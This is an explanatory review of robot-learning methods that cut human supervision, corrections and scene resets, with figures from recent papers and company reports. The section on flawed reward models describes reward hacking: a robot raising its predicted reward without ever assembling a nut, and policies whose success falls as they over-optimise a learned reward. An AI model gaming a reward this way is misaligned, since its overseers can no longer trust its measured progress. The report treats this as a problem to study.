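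On three real-robot tasks, with one person supervising, Q-OIL reached success rates 10% to 50% higher than other methods with almost 30% less human effort. Teegavarapu and colleagues also used it to improve a pretrained VLA on two tasks that need two arms, and compared it with a method that combined RL with direct imitation of the corrections. On the first task, putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the comparison method in none. On the second, pouring coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the comparison method in three, a gap that chance could explain.

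Humanoid robots make the problem worse. *ROVE* (2026), a paper from XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes how an operator in a motion-capture system takes over a humanoid with dexterous hands. The software pauses the robot, and the operator tries to match its pose before taking control. The match is never perfect, so the operator often begins by hesitating, pulling a hand back or continuing from a position that is about to fail. The paper calls this the adaptation stage, and the real recovery begins only after it.

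A policy trained with HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does in a takeover, did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone on both test tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster. It often hesitated the way the operators had.

ROVE, their own method, works much like RECAP but assumes less about the quality of corrections. It applies the penalty for a failed attempt at the end of the adaptation stage, so the operator's fumbling counts as part of the failure. Its value function also gives more weight to the better outcomes in the data, because an average over many clumsy recoveries would underestimate what the robot could achieve from the same position. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 57% to 87% with the toaster. ROVE also had a higher average success rate than a version of RECAP that marked everything after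 the adaptation stage as positive. The researchers tested each policy only 20 times on the whiteboard and 30 times with the toaster, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gains over three rounds are convincing.

These results matter for companies that plan to learn from remote operators. Weave's robots have simple grippers, which are fairly easy to control from a distance, but 1X's operators have to control a humanoid. If they struggle as XPENG's operators did, 1X will learn less from an hour of takeovers on NEO than Weave does from an hour at a laundromat, unless 1X's training method can separate the good parts of a takeover from the bad.

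### One specialist at a time

RECAP starts from a generalist, and its value function learns from many tasks before any fine-tuning. Amin and colleagues then improved each task separately, producing one specialist for boxes, another for espresso and others for laundry, so nothing the box specialist learned reached the laundry specialists. Each new round restarted from the pretrained model, because continuing from the previous round's policy risked gradual drift.

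The cost of repeating this for many tasks would be manageable. The two rounds of box assembly included 720 attempts with corrections, each limited to ten minutes, so an expert would have watched for at most 120 hours. A thousand such tasks would take up to 120,000 hours, or about 60 years of one person's full-time work, which would cost $2.4 million at $20 an hour. Each round also used about 200 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a thousand tasks with two rounds each would need about 400,000 processor hours.

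But a company would then have a thousand specialists rather than one policy that can do all thousand tasks. It could add all the recordings to the next pretraining run, as Physical Intelligence did with Weave's data, but the resulting generalist might lose some of the specialists' speed and precision. Amin and colleagues mention training a final generalist from scratch in the 2025 version of their paper, but they report results only for the specialists.

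The estimate also assumes that each task stays roughly the same after training. Amin and colleagues mostly tested their policies in the settings where they had collected the data. They did run the laundry policy in a home outside its training data, where it folded 50 unfamiliar items over more than two hours without interruption. That is a good sign for laundry, which had the most varied training of the three kinds of work. They report no similar test with a new box design or an unfamiliar espresso machine, where a specialist policy might need human correction again.

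## Improvement without a human corrector

Physical Intelligence's robots got faster at folding T-shirts over two rounds of RECAP practice with no human corrections, but people still labeled the outcomes and reset the scene. Without a corrector, someone or something still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, reset the scene, choose what the robot should practice, and keep it from damaging itself or its surroundings.

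Even if robots never need correction, judging their attempts and resetting the scene can keep fan-out low. Suppose a robot works alone for a minute per attempt, and a person then spends 20 seconds resetting the scene and five seconds recording the result. By the fan-out formula, that person could serve 60/25 + 1, or about 3.4 robots.

### Judging success with a learned model

A reward model is a learned model that scores how well an attempt is going, in place of a human judge. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, built one from the same network as the policy. They trained a vision-language model on demonstrations to choose the robot's next movement and also to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. The reward for a movement is the drop in that prediction:

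reward = steps remaining before the movement − steps remaining after it

If the prediction falls from 40 to 37, the reward is 3. If the robot drops a peg and the prediction jumps from 5 to 60, the reward is −55. When the prediction nears zero, the software records a success and ends the attempt. RECAP's value function makes a similar prediction but learns from outcomes that people labeled. Ghasemipour and colleagues also kept the scoring copy of the model fixed while they trained the policy.

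The method was tested on real robots that push colored blocks around a table, following instructions such as "move the blue cube to the green star". Three or four robots practiced for about 20 hours while one person watched them all, giving no labels and only resetting a table when a block fell off or after three to five minutes without a reshuffle. Success rose from about 62% to about 87%. The result was almost the same whether the starting policy had learned from 20% or 80% of the available demonstrations, so 20 hours of practice raised success far more than quadrupling the human data did.

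The researchers then replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which appeared in none of the demonstrations. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, success rose from 63% to 85%, and the robots had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips so that it didn't spin. The reward model was therefore useful for a new object, probably because of what the network had learned from web data. In simulation, practice worked much worse with a reward model whose vision and language parts had never been trained together. Pushing objects around a flat table is still a relatively easy task, because there is little to break and there are few ways to get stuck.

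Dyna Robotics used a reward model on a harder task, folding restaurant napkins. The company announced that its DYNA-1 model had folded napkins for 24 hours with a pair of stationary arms and no human intervention, succeeding 99.4% of the time at 60% of human speed (Dyna Robotics, 2025). It reported more than 800 folded napkins, while Allinson (2025), in *Dyna Robotics unveils ‘breakthrough in robust, real-world embodied AI’*, reported more than 700. Either total implies about two minutes per napkin and four or five failures.

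Dyna's earlier models usually needed human correction after an hour or two, according to Allinson. As the company kept training with the reward model, its robots went from needing frequent human help to running alone for eight hours, then for 24 hours at low speed, then for 24 hours at the reported speed. Dyna does not say how often the robots first needed help or how many hours people spent on the training.

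The napkin run is good evidence that a robot can learn to recover from its own mistakes on one task, but it is a single run, and a robot that needed help once a day on average would still need none on about one day in three. Dyna also reports that DYNA-1 worked at a customer's site where it had never trained, and that its skills transferred to laundry and food packaging, but gives no figures for either.

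### When the reward model is wrong

Errors in a reward model do the most damage at the start of a new task. Suppose the model wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 10% of successful ones. If the policy succeeds 5% of the time, 4.5% of all attempts are successes that the model passes and 9.5% are failures that it passes, so about two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are failures. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, only about 1% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

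In practice the error rate does not stay at 10%, because training strengthens whatever the reward model scores highly, including behavior that only looks like success. Researchers call this reward hacking. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot learning to assemble a nut with rewards from an off-the-shelf vision-language model. The predicted reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task.

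Models built for robotics make such mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that rephrasing the task can make a reward model give the same attempt contradictory scores. This is a problem for a generalist policy, whose tasks are defined by the wording of an instruction.

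Sometimes the cameras cannot show whether the robot succeeded. In a simulated test by Ghasemipour and colleagues, a robot had to push a peg all the way into a socket, but no camera view showed whether the peg had reached the end, so they added a bonus based on the peg's position in the simulator. A real robot would need a sensor in the socket or a person to check.

Very reliable policies need even more accurate reward models. Humanoid, which builds robots for factories and warehouses, aims for 99.9% success, according to its *KinetIQ Ascend*. Such a policy would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. A reward model that mislabeled 1% of successes as failures would add about ten more, so most of the failures in the training data would be false.

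People also have to decide when to stop the practice. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that success could peak and then fall as practice continued, and they suspect that the policy was over-optimizing the reward. The reward could keep rising while success falls, so someone has to measure real success separately.

Humanoid found that a rising success rate can be misleading too. In one training run the reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the reward for a frozen copy of the starting policy rose just as much, because conditions around the robot had changed. The company now uses the frozen policy for about 10% of attempts and counts only the difference between the two policies' results as progress.

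### Resetting the scene

A robot can reset a scene by undoing its own work. *RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains two policies for each skill, one to perform it and one to reverse it. For example, one policy puts a tube of makeup primer into a drawer and the other takes it out. A vision-language model runs this loop. It examines the camera images, writes the instruction for the VLA, checks whether the step worked and then starts the reversing policy. If it cannot solve a problem, it calls a person.

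Li and colleagues, most of whom work at AgiBot, tested the method on four skills used in tidying a vanity table. They gave each skill a fixed number of human demonstrations and added 50 new recordings in each of five rounds. They tested each policy 50 times:

| Skill | Reversal succeeded | Skill succeeded, round 1 | Skill succeeded, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a bottle of lotion | 72% | 42% | 86% |
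| Putting primer in a drawer and closing it | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Inserting a lipstick into a narrow slot | 86% | 4% | 46% |
| Wiping up a spill with a tissue | 78% | 22% | 52% |

The reversals worked fairly well from the start because the researchers designed them to be easier than the skills themselves. But the four reversals succeeded 78% of the time on average, so one reset in four or five failed. If the robot could retry with the same chance of success, about one reset in 20 would fail twice.

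Retrying helps only when a failure leaves the scene much as it was. If the gripper misses the lotion bottle, the robot can try again, but if it knocks the bottle over, the robot needs a different skill to stand it up. Li and colleagues write that people often had to fix such scenes early on, and that the system later gained recovery policies that could do it. They do not say how many of these problems still needed a person by the fifth round.

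The method still needed 46% of the human time and one-eighth of the interventions required to collect the same amount of data by hand. Li and colleagues do not report how many hours either approach took. Their training data also included human interventions after failed attempts, so the improvement did not come entirely from practice without people.

Many tasks cannot practically be reversed. A robot can shake out a folded shirt, but it cannot unchop an onion or turn espresso back into ground coffee. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a workable reversal exists, but they do not explain how the robot reversed the wiping task, which would require putting the spill back.

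### Preventing damage

A robot that learns by trial and error has to try movements that nobody has checked. Humanoid has trained robots around the clock on three production tasks that involve heavy objects and routine collisions. Its robot arms yield on impact, which reduces the force, but an arm cannot yield further once a joint reaches its limit.

Humanoid therefore added a second safeguard. When the force measured at the wrist crosses a threshold, the software stops the robot and replays its recent commands in reverse to pull the arm back. This also ends the attempt, so the robot loses the reward for finishing. The safeguard triggered less often as training went on, which suggests that the policy learned to avoid the contacts that set it off.

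The results are among the strongest for practice on physical robots. With only days of robot time, throughput rose by 42% for feeding steel rings onto a conveyor and by 85% for handing items to a person, and it more than doubled for lifting storage totes. The success rate rose from 80% to 98% on the handover task and from 78% to 99% on the totes.

A force limit can keep a collision from wrecking an arm, but it would miss harm that involves little force, such as a hot iron left on a shirt or a glass placed too close to the edge of a table. Engineers can design a factory workstation to prevent most such accidents, but they cannot do that for every kitchen. Humanoid also expects people to stay involved after its robots ship, since it plans to turn supervisors' interventions into rewards for further training.

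### A learned agent as the corrector

The corrector's own job can also go to software. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, started from HIL-SERL, the method in which a person watches a robot practice and takes over when necessary. They replaced most of the person's work with a small network that decides who or what controls the robot. It has three choices:

- let the learning policy continue;
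- steer the arm back to a point on the path of a successful demonstration;
- run a program written around the task, which estimates where the objects are and then moves the arm and gripper.

The network bases each choice on the camera image and the results of its recent choices. It learns from the task's reward which choice works best, with a small penalty for using either form of help. Because the program works, the network might keep choosing it, and the policy would get no practice. The system therefore regularly makes the policy work alone, for longer periods as the policy improves. A person can still take over for safety.

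Lin and colleagues tested the method on one robot arm with five tasks: moving a ring, inserting a tube, plugging in a USB connector, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL, in which a person makes the corrections. The trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, and those trained with HIL-SERL succeeded 83.67% of the time. Two earlier systems that automate part of the corrector's job needed human control for 14% and 19% of steps.

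At those rates, an hour of training would require about 32 minutes of human control with HIL-SERL and 28 seconds with the new method. The gap in success rates is less impressive because Luo and colleagues had reached 100% with HIL-SERL on their own tasks, so a more skilled operator or longer training might have closed it.

The robot needed about as much help as before. Assistance of all kinds took up 56% of training steps, and nearly all of it was automatic. The help did taper off as intended, with the ring policy's share of control rising from 36% to 91% as its success rose from zero to 88%.

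The task program seems to contain most of what a human corrector would know. When Lin and colleagues removed the program, success fell to zero on both tasks they checked, ring transfer and towel folding, the same as with no help. Removing the demonstration path instead left success at 50% and 47%. Someone, or perhaps a coding model, has to prepare such a program for each task, and the 0.77% excludes that work. It also excludes the time a person spent ready to stop the arm, which could be the whole training run of 29 to 131 minutes per task.

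The method is therefore most useful where a program can already do much of the job. Software can estimate a ring's position fairly easily, but a heap of mixed laundry would be much harder, and Weave still uses people for that.

### Choosing what to practice

Engineers chose the tasks in all of these experiments. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried to automate the choice by training another model to look at the table and propose an instruction. This model supplied half of the robots' instructions at first, and the researchers gradually raised its share to 100%. Success seemed to improve on all the tasks, but they left out the results because some operators had set up the robots incorrectly part of the time.

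Choosing good practice tasks also depends on accurate scores. The policy learns little from tasks it always completes, and tasks it never completes give it no successes to learn from. A reward model that scores failures as successes could lead the software to drop the tasks that need more practice.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL*, automated a narrower choice, which is where in a task the robot should practice. Their method has three stages:

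1. Engineers leave the VLA unchanged and use RL to train a small specialist network for each task. The specialist adds an adjustment to each movement the VLA proposes.
2. The VLA starts the task and runs for a random number of steps. The specialist then takes over and finishes, and the system records the attempt.
3. Engineers fine-tune the VLA on the successful recordings.

Like a human corrector in DAgger, the specialist shows the VLA how to recover from situations the VLA itself reached. Xiao and colleagues tested this by having a real arm pick up a cube and insert a peg. After 200 teleoperated demonstrations, the specialists reached 100% success within two hours of practice, without human interventions. The VLA fine-tuned on the specialists' recordings picked up the cube in all 30 tests, while a copy fine-tuned on human demonstrations picked it up in 10 of 30. Both versions inserted the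 peg every time.

The difference on the cube task came mostly from one corner of the table. The weaker policies often pushed the cube into that corner and got the gripper stuck. No human demonstration included that situation, but the VLA had reached it on its own, so the specialist's recordings showed how to get out.

The method still needed people to record the demonstrations, collect examples of success and failure to train a reward model for each task, and move the peg's hole between attempts. The cube task needed no resets only because it used a specially printed desk. If each demonstration took a minute, including the reset, 200 of them would take more than three hours. RaC needed five hours of human data to teach a robot to hang shirts, a harder task, so it is not clear that removing the corrector saved much human time.

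In a longer test, two arms repeatedly inserted a graphics card into a motherboard and unplugged it. Unplugging the card reset the task for the next insertion. After up to eight hours of training on each of four stages, the arms ran for an hour without help. Some attempts failed, but the arms recovered from their mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues worked at a much larger scale in simulation, where their specialists succeeded more than 95% of the time on over 120 tasks. When they fine-tuned the VLA on specialist data from a tenth of a 90-task set, it succeeded in 24% of attempts at the remaining tasks, compared with 21% after training on the same amount of human demonstrations. Training on the VLA's own successful attempts, without a specialist, gave only 6%. Human demonstrations still worked better on longer tasks that combine several skills.

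A simulator judges success and resets the scene automatically, so these experiments avoided most of the work that people do on real robots. Each simulated specialist practiced for 250,000 steps. At the real arm's 20 steps a second, that is about three and a half hours, so 120 specialists would need about 420 robot-hours. A company could easily afford the robot time, but building 120 reward models and 120 ways of resetting the scene would be harder.

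### What 1X has shown and what it predicts

1X's World Model takes a camera image and a written request, and uses a video model to generate several seconds of footage in which the robot, NEO, performs the task. A second model works out which movements would take NEO from one frame to the next, and the robot then carries them out.

The approach needs less robot data than a typical VLA. 1X (2026) took a video model trained on web video and adapted it using 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of robot data, almost all of it picking things up and putting them down. The model that extracts movements was trained on another 400 hours of robot data, including random movements.

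1X then tested NEO 30 times on each of eight tasks, including ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and using a watering can. NEO had some success on tasks that its robot data did not cover, which is good evidence that video of people can teach a robot new movements. Pouring cereal and drawing a smiley face remained difficult. Success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 30% to 45% when the system generated eight videos and the robot carried out the best one. 1X says a person can choose the video, and it has left automating the choice to future work.

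The system was also slow, taking 11 seconds to generate five seconds of movement and another second to extract the actions. If the robot waits for each video, it moves for less than a third of the time and cannot react to a slip until the next video. 1X's figures date from January, and the speed has probably improved since then.

1X has not shown that NEO improves through its own experience, because its tests did not include a round of practice followed by retraining. The company predicts that a modest success rate on many tasks will start a "flywheel", in which NEO tries tasks, evaluates the results and improves its policy. It writes that "NEO can only improve from here", and its press release describes the system as the first major step toward robots that teach themselves anything a human can do.

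The prediction is plausible, since Ghasemipour and colleagues got large gains from practice after starting at about 62%. But "only improve" is too strong, because their policy got worse when they trained it for too long, and the nut-assembly robot never learned the task. A home is also a harder place to practice than a laboratory. If NEO drops cereal on the floor while practicing pouring, the owner will probably have to clean it up.

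### Many tasks at once

The systems automate different parts of the work, and none removes all of it. The table covers physical robots only.

| Source | Tasks | Human work that remained | What the source counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics | Napkin folding | Unspecified help during training | Interventions in one 24-hour run |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Pushing blocks, pushing a banana | Demonstrations, and one person resetting up to four robots | Robots per person and length of practice |
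| Li and colleagues | Four tidying skills | Demonstrations, fixing scenes, answering calls for help | Time and interventions, relative to manual collection |
| Humanoid | Three factory and warehouse tasks | Demonstrations, defining success for each task | Days of robot time |
| Lin and colleagues | Five tasks on one arm | Demonstrations, a program for each task, a person ready to stop the robot | Share of steps under human control |
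| Xiao and colleagues | Cube picking, peg insertion, a graphics-card loop | Demonstrations, examples for the reward models, moving the hole | Number of demonstrations |
| 1X | Eight main test tasks, with no practice on them | Collecting robot data | Hours of data |

None of these experiments shows one policy on a physical robot improving by itself across many different tasks. Xiao and colleagues come closest, because they trained a single VLA on recordings from several specialist policies, but their tests on physical robots covered only a few tasks. Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots practiced many instructions at once, but all involved pushing one block to another. Dyna Robotics describes its robots as mastering "one task at a time" and expects even DYNA-2, its newer model pretrained on human video, to need hours of fine-tuning for new tasks.

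There are signs that practice on one task can help with others. Humanoid found that a robot that practiced picking up one object got better at picking up objects it had not practiced on. Ghasemipour and colleagues noticed that practicing moving one block to another also improved the robots' performance on other block-pushing instructions, but did not publish measurements.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) argues that autonomous improvement has mostly been limited to single tasks, and it trains a generalist policy with RL on a diverse set of tasks at once. The policy improved on those tasks and on some it had not practiced. If adding practice tasks keeps producing larger gains on new ones, engineers will not have to prepare rewards and resets for every job a robot might do. For that to reduce staffing in homes and warehouses, the gains would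 have to appear on physical robots, and any measure of the labor saved would have to include the time people spend judging, resetting and watching the robots.

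## Broader pretraining and simpler forms of human guidance

Robots that practice alone still need people to judge, reset and watch them. Another way to reduce human help, without trying to eliminate it, is to start with a policy trained on much broader data, so that it fails in fewer situations. A company can also let people help in ways that take less skill and equipment than teleoperation, such as talking to the robot.

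### How breadth changes the failures that remain

A policy trained only on white shirts in one room may fail when the shirt is striped or the table is lower. Broad pretraining removes many of these failures because the network has already trained on images of many shirts and tables. Failures are harder to remove this way when a task needs a movement that appears nowhere in the training data or more precision than the policy has, or when a customer's site differs from the laboratory in some small but important way.

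Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) write in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* that the best VLAs generalize well semantically but struggle with physical motions that were not in their training data. Such a policy might identify a bottle with a childproof cap but be unable to push down and twist at the same time.

Broader training data can also reduce precision. In *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?*, Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the same VLA on five hours of robot demonstrations, and gave one copy another five hours of first-person recordings of people doing the same tasks. In unfamiliar scenes, the extra recordings raised success from 20% to 40% at putting objects into a container and from 30% to 45% at placing a cup on a saucer. In familiar scenes, success on both tasks fell by ten percentage points. Each test seems to have had about 20 attempts,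 judging by the round percentages, so that drop would be two attempts. It may also shrink with more data.

### π0.7 on unfamiliar tasks and robots

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. It is a single VLA trained on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, video of people, human interventions and robots' own attempts, including failures. Ordinary imitation of such a mixture produces a policy that averages good and bad behavior. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by labeling the recordings with the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is running, its input always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes, much as RECAP's input always contains the positive mark.

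RECAP left open whether a company could merge its specialists into one policy without losing their skill. π0.7 matched the RECAP specialists on laundry, boxes and espresso with no extra training for any of these tasks, and it completed more jobs per hour on varied laundry and boxes. It did so partly because it had trained on recordings of the specialists. When the researchers left robots' own attempts out of the training data, it did worse on all of these tasks. A generalist can therefore learn skills that people taught to specialists.

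Those tasks were all in the training data, and on such tasks π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time. On tasks that the training data lacked or included only for other robots, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60% to 80%. The new tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping a pair of headphones.

Much of this ability seems to come from the variety of the data. The researchers trained one version without the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on new tasks.

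The most demanding test used a pair of heavy industrial arms for which there was no laundry data. π0.7 folded shirts with them 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators, who had folded shirts only with lighter robots, succeeded 80.6% of the time on the same arms. These were their first attempts, without practice, on a robot that is hard to steer. The result still suggests that a company could collect demonstrations on cheap, light robots and use them for heavier ones.

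It is hard to say how new any of these tasks were. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their data covers so many scenes that related skills may appear under other labels. For their best-known example, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, they found only two air fryer recordings of their own, both showing a robot closing the fryer, plus some from the public dataset DROID. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that the DROID robot opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the test.

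For a company that wants fewer interventions, the difficulty of predicting which new tasks will work matters more than whether the robot succeeds by recombining skills or recalling a similar case. Lucy Shi, one of the researchers, said it is hard to track where the model's knowledge comes from or where it will fail, according to BusinessGhana. A company that cannot predict the failures has to keep someone available for every new task, including those the robot would have completed alone.

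### DYNA-2 and a million hours of human video

DYNA-2, which Dyna Robotics announced in August 2026, has broader pretraining still. Dyna pretrained it on more than a million hours of first-person video of people cooking, tidying, folding and assembling things, with no robot data. Software tracks the hands in the video, and their positions serve as approximate movement labels. The model learns to predict both the next frames and the next movements. When controlling a robot, it generates only the movements, so the robot does not have to wait for the model to generate a video, which 1X's NEO had to do in January.

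Dyna trained versions on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours, then fine-tuned each on at most ten hours of robot data for each of 14 tasks. gmagazine, which republished a MarkTechPost article on Dyna's technical report, gives these scores:

| Hours of human video | Average of 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
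| 10,000 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

Dyna Robotics says that performance improves smoothly with every added hour of video, without plateaus. The average does rise at every step, but most of its gain between 100,000 and a million hours came from one task. If all 14 tasks count equally, the lockbox key task, which had been impossible with less video, accounts for about six of the eight points gained. The other 13 tasks improved by only about two points each on average.

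The press release also says that success on high-precision manufacturing tasks rose from 20% to 80–90%, but topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that this figure comes from a single task.

Smaller experiments also find that each further gain takes much more video. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), policies succeeded in 69.5% of tests with no human video, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000 hours. Success followed the formula

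success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

so each tenfold increase in video adds the same number of points, here about 4.4. At that pace, going from 80% to 90% would take nearly two million hours. A tenfold increase is much easier to buy in video than in teleoperation, because people can record it while doing work they would do anyway.

Dyna's comparison at customers' sites is more relevant to interventions. In house, both DYNA-2 and its predecessor DYNA-1 met production standards nearly 100% of the time. At sites where neither had trained, staff who had not helped develop the models passed DYNA-2's work 87% of the time and DYNA-1's 46%. If someone has to redo every piece that fails, they would redo 13 of every 100 pieces with DYNA-2 and 54 with DYNA-1.

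The same comparison shows that in-house success rates can be a poor guide to performance at a new site, even for the model behind the 24-hour napkin run. A purchaser who relied on them would have expected almost no rejects but received more rejects than good pieces. Even with DYNA-2, a site that processes 100 pieces an hour would get a reject about every five minutes until someone adapted the policy.

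### Why interventions can come back

A policy that can do a thousand tasks may still be unreliable at each of them. Han, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *HIL-UMI* that a customer's robot, cameras, workspace and required precision can all differ from those in pretraining. Even tiny differences can worsen results. Doriwala and colleagues spent hours looking for the cause of poor results before they found that something had bumped the camera mount.

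New tasks can cause a large share of a robot's failures even when they are a small share of its work. Suppose 90% of its jobs are familiar tasks, where it succeeds 95% of the time, and 10% are new tasks, where it succeeds 70% of the time, the middle of π0.7's range. It then fails 7.5% of its jobs, and new tasks cause 40% of those failures.

Companies also tend to give better robots longer jobs. Levine told Patel that the eventual goal is a robot that follows one standing instruction for six months or a year: have dinner ready at six, do the laundry on Saturday, check in every Monday about the shopping. Suppose a policy needs help once in 100 steps and folds laundry in jobs of 50 steps, so it needs one intervention every two jobs. A later version needs help once in 1,000 steps, and the company lets it do a whole day's housework of 2,000 steps. Each job now needs two interventions, four times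 as many as before, although the policy is ten times as reliable.

In that example the operators are still better off, because interventions per hour have fallen tenfold if each step takes as long as before. Their workload per robot-hour rises only if the new work is harder at each step. It probably is, because companies start with the easiest jobs. Suppose a company accepts any job that needs at most four interventions an hour, since beyond that the help costs more than the job earns. When a better policy brings jobs that used to need ten an hour down to four, the company takes them on, and the robots doing them need help as often as those on its hardest old jobs did.

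This effect is limited because companies don't have to take hard jobs, and jobs just beyond a robot's ability may run out. Weave halved its interventions per load while its robots kept doing the same laundry, and a business that stays with one kind of work can keep such gains. The argument applies mainly to general-purpose robots, whose makers promise more tasks with each version. Each added task brings many rare failures of its own, so the total amount of human help can fall only if broad pretraining improves faster than companies add tasks.

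### Coaching in words

To help a robot by teleoperation, a person needs a headset or a pair of control arms that match the robot's, and training to use them. A person can give spoken help without either, but Levine told Patel, in discussing π0.5, that speech works only once the policy can carry out simple instructions.

Coaching trains the high-level part of the policy, which generates the next step in words before the robot moves. A robot that fails to clean a kitchen may be able to make every movement it needs but choose the wrong next step. A person's instruction replaces the high-level part's output at that moment, and the recording becomes an example of the correct output.

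Ai and colleagues used the method to teach π0.7 new tasks with kitchen appliances, which can take up to five minutes and many steps. When asked only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot did part of the task after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave it instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train the high-level part to predict the person's next instruction from the camera images, the task and the earlier instructions. On five tasks that nobody had teleoperated it through, the robot then worked alone about as well as it had with a live coach.

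Coaching saves equipment and training, but it is less clear how much time it saves. A coach has to watch the whole attempt, so a five-minute session takes as much of a person's time as a five-minute demonstration. Any time saved depends on whether the robot needs fewer coaching sessions than demonstrations, and Ai and colleagues do not report that comparison.

Choosing the right words can also take time. According to BusinessGhana, Shi said that an early version of the air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that about half an hour of rewording the instructions raised this to 95%. That is much faster than collecting hundreds of demonstrations, but a homeowner might give up long before finding the right words, and would be unable to tell whether the wording or the robot was at fault.

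Language instructions cannot give a policy a movement it lacks. They are also vague about movements it has, since "open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle. Physical Intelligence partly solves this with a second model that turns each instruction into an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The image helps with positions and grips, but it does not show how much force to use, such as how hard to press a lid to close it.

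### Steering with sketches

A person can often point to the right place more easily than describe it. In *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the user draws a line on the robot's camera image, marks a target point or gives a rough direction. The system turns this into a complete movement in two stages:

1. A small VLA produces a draft movement from the sketch. It learned to do this from 500 recordings of a robot moving around. Software looked at where the gripper actually went in each recording, drew the line that would have asked for that path, and distorted it slightly, because people draw imprecisely.
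2. The robot's usual policy refines the draft. Many policies generate a movement by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. RoboPrompt starts instead from a mixture of draft and noise:

starting point = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

The robot follows the draft exactly when γ is 0 and ignores the person when γ is 1. γ rises with each new stretch of movement, so the robot follows the person closely at first and gradually returns to its own policy. The full method also makes the noise depend partly on the draft, which smooths the change. The underlying policy needs no retraining to accept sketches, and the method worked with three different policies.

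The steered attempts then become training data. Zou and colleagues keep successful attempts that resemble expert demonstrations and did not take too long, and mix them in equal parts with the original data. Steered robots often hesitate or grip repeatedly, so training on unfiltered successes made the robot's movements jerkier. XPENG's humanoid similarly picked up its operators' hesitation.

Two or three rounds of this raised π0.5's success by an average of 15.5% on three tasks: inserting bread into a toaster, hanging a cup on a peg and pushing a ball across an uneven platform. The average number of interventions, apparently per attempt, fell from 2.86 to 1.60. On the bread task, the average over the three policies fell from 2.60 to 0.47.

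Six volunteers also tried the system after a five-minute introduction. They got about as far through the bread task as experienced users, although they needed more interventions. The test was small, with only 30 attempts, but it is good evidence that steering this way takes little training. Zou and colleagues did not time sketching against teleoperation, so it is unclear how much time sketching saves. The original policies also still needed 100 teleoperated demonstrations for each task.

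Sketches could not fix every kind of error. One of the three policies moved in the direction the person asked for in 100% of interventions, but its average progress through the task was only 52% to 62%, depending on where the bread had to go. A line on a flat image does not specify force and gives only indirect information about depth. RoboPrompt also steers only the position and angle of the gripper and cannot yet control a hand with several fingers, so it would be of limited use for a humanoid such as NEO.

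### Corrections without the robot

HIL-UMI collects human corrections without a robot. A person does the task by hand with a portable gripper that carries a camera, in front of a second, fixed camera. As the person works, the current policy receives the same images on a nearby computer and predicts what it would do. When the predictions differ sharply from the person's actions, the system prompts the person to record a demonstration from that point to the end of the current step.

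The policy makes ten predictions each time, because there may be several good ways to continue. Han and colleagues measure disagreement with a quantity called the energy score:

score = average distance from the predictions to the person's movement − ½ × average distance between the predictions

Suppose a person passes an obstacle on the left. If all ten predictions go right, at distance d from the person's path, the score is d. If five go left and five go right, the first average is d/2 and the second is about 0.56d, so the score is about 0.22d. The system is therefore much less likely to ask for a demonstration when some of the policy's predictions already match the person's path. In Fleet-DAgger, a choice between equally good movements could make a policy look as if it needed help.

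The policy trains on the new recordings together with the earlier data. As in RECAP, a second model marks which of the original movements made good progress. All the new movements count as good.

Han and colleagues compared the handheld method with HG-DAgger on a real robot, on a task of sorting pens and toys into two drawers. Each frame took 73 milliseconds to collect with the handheld gripper and 413 with the robot, 5.63 times as long. At those rates, collecting 12,000 frames would take about 15 minutes by hand and 83 minutes with the robot. The handheld method also finished about five points higher on a 100-point progress scale.

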